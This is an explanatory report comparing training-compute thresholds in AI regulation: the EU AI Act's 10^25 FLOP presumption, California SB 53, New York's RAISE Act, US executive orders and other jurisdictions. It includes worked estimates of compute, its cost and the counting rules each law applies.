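# Converging training-compute reporting thresholds across the EU, the US and other jurisdictions

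## What training compute is and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU and the United States have used it to identify the models they most want to watch. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can handle many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and a US presidential order that is no longer in force set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers whose models cross a threshold have duties that differ from law to law, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

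### FLOP, FLOP/s and training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.13. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares the number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The two terms are easy to confuse in print, especially when people write "FLOPs" for the plural, so Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, advises regulators to write "FLOP" for the quantity. He would have preferred plain "operations" in the EU text, because training may one day use another kind of arithmetic. The US order already covered "integer or floating-point operations".

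A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Both steps require arithmetic operations, and training compute is the total number of those operations. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first phase on broad data. The later phases are fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts.

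Lawmakers choose the counting rule, which determines what computation is included in the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas EU lawmakers also included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Two laws that use the same number but different counting rules therefore have different thresholds.

### How large 10^25 and 10^26 are

Numbers of this size mean little until someone turns them into chips and money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for doing so:

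cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The expression in brackets is the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour. For the peak speed, they use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the figure for Nvidia's H800, which is the same as for the better-known H100. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a chip achieves in practice, which they put between 15% and 35% for pre-training. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a market report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract as $2.35 an hour in March 2026. The table below combines these inputs, using a month of 730 hours.

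| Utilisation | 10^25 FLOP: chip-months | 10^25 FLOP: rent | 10^26 FLOP: chip-months | 10^26 FLOP: rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11,000 | $19 million | 110,000 | $189 million |
| 25% | 15,400 | $26 million | 154,000 | $264 million |
| 15% | 25,700 | $44 million | 257,000 | $440 million |

At 25% utilisation, a developer reaches 10^25 FLOP with about 5,100 chips running for three months, and 10^26 with about 51,000. A single chip would need nearly 1,300 years to reach 10^25. H800s have slower memory and slower links between chips than H100s, so a developer renting H100s should get results closer to the top row. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect because it keeps chips less busy, so the same number of operations costs more.

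The price also changes. SemiAnalysis found the same contract at $1.70 in October 2025, and at that price the 10^26 run in the middle row would have been about $70 million cheaper.

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). At the table's prices, that sum buys between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the table's estimates are at least roughly consistent with Anthropic's account.

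These prices cover only the final run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed ideas and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. At those shares, total research compute spending is four to ten times the cost of the final runs. A $264 million run is therefore consistent with the claim in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry commentary, that a cutting-edge model is now a multi-billion-dollar undertaking that only five companies have been able to pay for.

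### Why legislators chose compute

The case for using training compute starts with scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as developers increase training compute, parameters and data. Ability at real tasks also rises with compute, but less smoothly. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped.

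Epoch AI, the research institute where Denain and Wu published their estimates, has in effect measured how closely compute and ability are linked. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch's researchers fitted curves relating compute to benchmark scores, then used the scores to estimate the compute. They tested the method on models whose true figure they knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 against a true 3.8 × 10^25, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high.

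That is decent for a single number, considering that the EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten. But the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and they excluded "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation they found holds among models built by similar methods but is looser across generations of methods.

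The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and limits that claim to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise ability considerably without changing that loss. His colleague Sam McCandlish added, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders cannot check this,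 but if it is true, a 10^26 threshold would miss some frontier models.

Training compute correlates with ability, but that is arguably the lesser part of its appeal, since benchmark scores track ability more directly. Its advantage over scores is that a developer can work it out before the run begins, from the model's planned design and the amount of data. Developers have every reason to do so, because the run ties up thousands of chips and a great deal of money. EU lawmakers relied on this when they asked for early notice. Recital 112, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the "considerable planning" and the "upfront allocation of compute resources" that training involves. Heim gives the example of cybersecurity, where a developer who knows that a run will be large can protect it against theft while it is still going on, whereas a safety test on the finished model would come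 too late for that.

Laws also use training compute because it is expensive, so a high threshold exempts almost all developers. A university laboratory or a start-up with a few hundred chips will not reach 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that line, from about a dozen developers. Only one or two of its estimates were clearly above 10^26, the firmest being for xAI's Grok-3. The list is incomplete, and the researchers named another 22 models that they could not confidently place below 10^25. Still, the number of affected companies is small.

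More models will exceed the thresholds as training compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier training compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 if past trends continue.

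Heim also argues that compute thresholds are harder to evade than limits on benchmark scores. A developer might hold down a model's score while leaving it about as capable as before, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. This argument depends heavily on the methods staying the same. Estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggest that better algorithms have been worth a doubling of the training compute budget every nine months, so a developer who benefits from them can stay below a fixed threshold without giving up much capability.

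### A filter, and three other kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever is above it. This definition does not refer to danger, and a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP may be harmful while one trained with 2 × 10^25 is harmless. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats compute as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and selects models for closer examination, which is then used to judge them.

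EU law partly follows this design. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. But the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk must evaluate it and report serious incidents before anyone has found anything wrong with it. For that provider, the filter already works like regulation, which is one reason people disagree about where to set the threshold.

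A capability threshold is triggered by what a model can do in tests, such as giving a novice useful help with making a pathogen. It matches legislators' concerns much more closely than a compute threshold does, but it is slower to apply and easier to dispute. The model has to be built before it can be tested, and someone then has to agree with the developer on which tests count and how hard the testers should try. The two kinds of threshold work together reasonably well, since compute can be used to select models for testing and the results can be used to decide what happens next.

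A cluster threshold applies to a computing facility, based on its speed in FLOP/s. The US order had one alongside its threshold for training runs. The size of a run depends on both the cluster's speed and how long the run lasts. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days, and one a tenth as fast takes just under four months. A cluster threshold therefore covers facilities that could do a large run, whether or not anyone does one.

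A revenue test applies rules according to a company's size, regardless of its model. Lawmakers have long used such tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some record-keeping. California now combines a revenue test with a compute test. Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year is a large frontier developer with heavier duties. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress in July 2026, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. A revenue test reliably exempts small firms, but that would include a small firm with a dangerous model.

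### From the US order to SB 53

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the first compute threshold anywhere. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As of April 2024, according to Heim, no publicly known model had reached 10^26. EU legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25. That summer California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that also relied on a compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, then asked a group of scholars for the study that became the California Report. President Trump revoked the Biden order on taking office in January 2025. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which made 10^26 a threshold in California law.

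The EU and California, which is home to many of the leading developers, now use thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Whether the two can converge depends on law and measurement, because a common threshold achieves little without a common counting rule and some way to revise both. Whether they should converge depends on what each government wants its threshold to catch, and a shared threshold may well be feasible but still a bad idea.

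## Finding which thresholds apply: the EU, the United States and other jurisdictions

A developer who has added up a model's training compute still has to find out the legal effect of each threshold. The developer can contest the EU presumption, but California offers no such procedure. The US federal government now selects models by classified tests and publishes no compute threshold.

### The EU presumption above 10^25

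Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, from the official consolidated text of the AI Act, presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is still what the model can do, but the threshold shifts the burden of proof onto the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. The consolidated text dates from 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, came into force and left the threshold unchanged.

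The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models explains how a provider can rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission that the model meets or will meet the threshold, and may attach arguments that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that expects to succeed therefore still has to comply while it waits, or risk having been in breach from the start.

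The Commission's FAQ is less clear about which arguments can succeed. One passage allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons" than limited capability, but the next mentions only models that lack high-impact capabilities. A provider with a weak model has the easier case, and one that concedes its model is highly capable would probably be unwise to rely on good safeguards. Rebuttal should also get easier for a model just above 10^25 as the most advanced models improve, because it is compared with them.

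### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use. Others are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The remaining two concern reach. One is the number of registered end-users, and the other is impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. A fairly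 small model could therefore become a candidate because many businesses use it.

The European Commission said in a preliminary statement about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it is designated. This matters for models that gain much of their ability from methods other than a larger training run.

Article 52(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its website, obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. That list is the place to look for a designation below 10^25. The Commission's FAQ describes the power to designate but names no model designated under it. Such a designation may still exist, so a company that needs certainty should check the list or ask the AI Office, the Commission department that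 supervises these models.

### The indicative line at 10^23

A model must be general-purpose before it can count as one with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, set a much lower compute threshold for general-purpose models than for systemic risk. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the document number as C(2025) 5045 final, which helps distinguish the final version from the earlier working paper. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two, the working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP and the Commission settled on 10^23.

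Under the final guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text. The Commission says in its FAQ that this much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

The 10^23 FLOP line is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech may lack the necessary generality even if its training took far more compute than that, and a model below the line may still count if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider who disregards the line should be prepared to justify doing so.

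Above 10^23, the provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers can be exempt from some of these duties. Above 10^25, the provider also has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemptions no longer apply at this level.

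The guidelines also set a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

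### The three triggers in order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but legislators and commentators still borrow from it. Section 4.2 set three numerical thresholds, each of which triggered a duty to report to the federal government.

The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The drafters worried that these models might help someone design a pathogen, but they are usually much smaller than language models and would have fallen below the general threshold.

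The cluster threshold covered machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. That is about 101,000 H100 chips at peak speed. At 25% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 46 days to complete 10^26 operations. The order did not specify a number format, and chips work faster on shorter numbers, so whether a cluster met the threshold could depend on which peak speed its owner used.

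*Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines the FLOPs in US training thresholds as operations per second.

### California, New York and Illinois

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its scope with three definitions. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started training one with the intention of passing 10^26 operations, so a company can qualify early in a training run.

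California does not presume anything about a model's capabilities. A developer who trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^26 operations has no procedure for showing that it is mediocre, and the state has no power to designate a dangerous model trained with less. CSIS reports that a draft of the bill would have had the attorney general propose ways of dealing with smaller developers, though covering them would still have required a new law. On smaller developers, the final Act contains only a finding that they may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

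Within this class, the $500 million revenue test looks at the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. The duties on either side of it differ as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
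| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |

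Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The text of SB 53 does not support CSIS's description of it as covering only developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that relied on that description could fail to file required incident reports. The Act applies from 1 January 2026, not January 2027 as CSIS states, because Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January. The Act also overrides city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a developer in San Francisco does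 not have to look for a municipal threshold.

According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. It also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their compute cost at least $5 million. Legislators probably wrote the distillation rule with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, whose R1 model seemed to offer high capability at low cost. They later dropped that rule, and the final text uses California's numbers, 10^26 operations and $500 million.

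Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS says New York's law covers only companies that meet the revenue test, but it says the same of California's, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue should read New York's definitions before concluding that it is exempt.

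Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by making third-party evaluation mandatory. The other two only require developers to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists all three states as having enacted such laws. CSIS says that SB 315 closely resembles the other two, but its discussion of covered models gives compute and revenue figures for California, New York and a Massachusetts bill, and none for Illinois. Laws with similar duties can still differ in scope, so a developer needs to check the Illinois statute for its thresholds and starting date.

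Other states may add to the list. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. Michigan's H.B. 4668 has no FLOP threshold and would cover developers whose compute spending exceeded both $5 million for a model and $100 million for all their models in the previous 12 months. Neither bill was law when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026.

### Federal policy since June 2026

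Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

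Under the order's voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order they come before release to the other trusted partners, which could be considerably earlier. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other compulsory permission to develop or release a model.

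The deadline was 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Next Web, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete on time, but its benchmarks and its threshold for covered models are classified. On 4 August, officials discussed a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

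A developer can't calculate its score on a secret test in advance, as it can its training compute. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could keep the tests secret and still publish a computing or capability screen, so that developers know when to expect a review. She points to export controls, which have long used public figures such as encryption key length and processor speed while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The proposal seems workable, provided the screen is not the only test, because a compute screen would miss a smaller model with unusual hacking ability, which the classified tests are supposed to find.

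"Voluntary" also needs some qualification. In June, the government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which De Mooy says led to a nineteen-day shutdown. She suspects that developers cooperate because they would lose more by resisting. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his title. A developer deciding whether to take part should therefore consider the government's other powers as well as the text of the order.

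Congress has not enacted a threshold, though Anthropic has proposed a federal one at 10^25. According to CSIS, the administration created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would override them. Neither step repeals the state thresholds, so developers have to follow them unless Congress or a court intervenes.

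### South Korea, the UK, Japan and China

South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute in a presidential decree under its AI Basic Act. Article 32 of the Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of covered systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way of responding to safety incidents. Compute alone does not appear to be enough for a system to be covered, because the decree also refers to the use of the most advanced technology and to the danger of serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A government can revise a decree more easily than a statute, so developers should check the current version.

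The UK has no statutory threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a UK code of practice for frontier AI with "comparable benchmarks", but describes it as emerging and non-statutory and gives no figure. This listing is therefore not evidence of a UK threshold of 10^25 or 10^26.

Neither Japan's 2025 AI promotion law nor China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI has a compute threshold. The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so a developer with little compute can have duties there that a larger developer with no public service in China does not. These are the best-known AI rules in each country but not all of the relevant law, so a company entering either market should also check more recent regulations.

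### One number, several legal effects

The table compares the thresholds. "Operations" includes integer arithmetic where the law does.

| Law or policy | Number | Object | Legal effect | Extra tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Rebuttable presumption of high impact capabilities, leading to systemic-risk duties | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
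| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP | Model | Indication that the model is general-purpose | Generates language, or images or video from text | Non-binding; July 2025 |
| US order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Model | Report to the government | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order 14110 | More than 10^23 operations | Biological model | Report to the government | Trained primarily on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
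| US order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Computing cluster | Report to the government | One data centre; networking above 100 gigabits per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation model and its developer | Defines who is a frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Frontier model and its developer | Defines who is regulated | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
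| Illinois SB 315 | No figure in CSIS's account | Frontier model and its developer | Safety duties, including third-party evaluation | No figure in CSIS's account | Enacted |
| US order 14409 | No compute number | Model | Voluntary government access before release | Classified test of cyber capabilities | In force; framework unpublished |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | AI system | Safety duties | Advanced technology and serious risk | In force since January 2026 |

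The same amount of training compute can bring a model under one jurisdiction's rules but not another's, depending on the type of model. Under US Executive Order 14110, a protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would have required a report to the government. Under the EU guidelines, the same model would probably not count as general-purpose, since it generates neither language nor images. A chatbot trained with the same compute would not have required a report under the order, but the guidelines indicate that it is a general-purpose model.

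The 10^26 threshold also has different legal effects in different jurisdictions. Under the Biden order it triggered a reporting requirement, in California it defines a class of companies, and in South Korea it is one of several conditions for safety duties. Negotiators who agreed on 10^26 would still have to decide which of these effects it should have.

Suppose a start-up with $80 million in annual revenue trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris, San Francisco and Seoul. In the EU it has the full systemic-risk duties, whatever its revenue, unless the Commission accepts its arguments. In California it must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. In South Korea its duties depend on the decree's other conditions. If the start-up had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead, it would be below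 the Californian and Korean thresholds, but its position in the EU would be the same. In both cases, it could find out whether the model is covered under order 14409 only through the classified cyber tests.

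## Counting the compute of one training run under each law

These outcomes assume that the start-up knows its total. Clusters don't measure this directly, so developers estimate training compute either from the model's design or from their use of chips. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for each method, and the provider may use either. The developer must then determine how much of the computing behind a model legally counts as training it.

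### Estimating from the model's design

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. This forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, therefore takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, in which the software calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. Adding them gives the standard estimate, often called 6ND:

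training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters (N) × number of training tokens (D)

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of California's. The Austrian regulator RTR has the same figure, according to Digital Magazin.

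The formula suits this model because it is dense: it uses every parameter on every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose a dense design to keep training stable. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and N should be the number of these active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" models but defines the parameter count as the total, so anyone who overlooks that restriction and applies the formula to a mixture-of-experts model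 will make this mistake.

6ND also leaves out attention, the arithmetic that relates each token to the others in the same text. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for an example training sequence of 8,192 tokens, while 6ND gives 1.99 × 10^16. At NVIDIA's rate, training on all 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 9% more than under 6ND.

The gap grows with the length of the text. In a footnote, the European Commission treats attention as negligible if a model's parameters greatly outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in its input context. The footnote appears to misstate the test, which every current language model passes. In the scaling-law paper it cites, the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) has to be much larger than one-twelfth of the tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so it easily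 passes the paper's test for a text of 8,192 tokens, but for one of 128,000 tokens the omission is no longer small. A developer who trains heavily on long documents should therefore count attention separately.

### Checking the result against the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. The peak speed of an H100 is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta reports a utilisation of about 40% for the main part of pre-training:

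(30.84 million × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16% above the 6ND figure. Attention accounts for some of the difference. The rest is probably because the 40% utilisation figure describes the phase when the cluster was running well, while the chip-hours may include slower phases and work lost to crashes. An average utilisation of 35% would bring the total down to 3.8 × 10^25. By either figure, the model is above the EU threshold and below California's.

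The same model card also gives 39.3 million chip-hours for all three models in the family combined, and NVIDIA also lists a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. Someone who used both figures by mistake would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that the model exceeds California's threshold. The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so using shorter numbers doesn't lower an EU provider's total.

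Recomputation complicates estimates based on utilisation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again when needed. Recalculating everything adds another forward pass, which changes the 6 in 6ND to an 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a formula with this 8 for Megatron-LM, a widely used training software package. The EU guidelines allow providers to leave recomputation out, but SB 53 has no such exclusion. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by 6ND would come to 1.07 × 10^26 with full recomputation, so a Californian developer would have to decide whether repeated arithmetic is part of the "computing power" that the Act refers to.

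### A model that crosses the EU threshold in reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, which is 22% below the EU threshold. The developer then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumption applies.

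Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate in advance than compute for pre-training, because the model writes much of its own training text by attempting tasks, and nobody knows exactly how long the attempts will be. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares the compute that several methods use. One of them, GRPO, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per update, with one of the forward passes run on a fixed reference copy of the model. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes four, for a total of eight. Writing the attempts usually adds another two. At ten operations, the 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would cover about four trillion tokens of attempts.

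The same paper found that total compute depends strongly on the length of the attempts. When a small model learned a more concise style of reasoning from a teacher model, each training step soon took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the teacher was twice the small model's size. Attempts can also be longer than planned. If the developer in the example had budgeted 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the planned total would have been 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and attempts just over 10% longer than expected would have taken the model past 10^25.

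### What each law includes

The European Commission tells providers that, as a general rule, they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold, and then lists exceptions. In SB 53, the California Legislature named a few things that the total "shall include". The threshold clause of Executive Order 14110, which Heim quotes, refers only to the computing power with which a model "was trained".

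| Computing | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 | Order 14110, threshold clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included by name | Not mentioned |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
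| Exploratory and failed runs | Excluded if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Merged or reused weights | Included, with the compute behind the original weights | Original run included when a developer modifies an earlier model; merging not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
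| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Integer operations | Not mentioned; the Act refers to floating-point operations | Included | Included |
| Margin of error | 30% | None | None |

The Californian list does not mention generating training data, but it begins with "shall include", so it may well be incomplete. A prosecutor could argue that generating the data is part of the "original training run", and a developer could argue the opposite with about as much support from the text.

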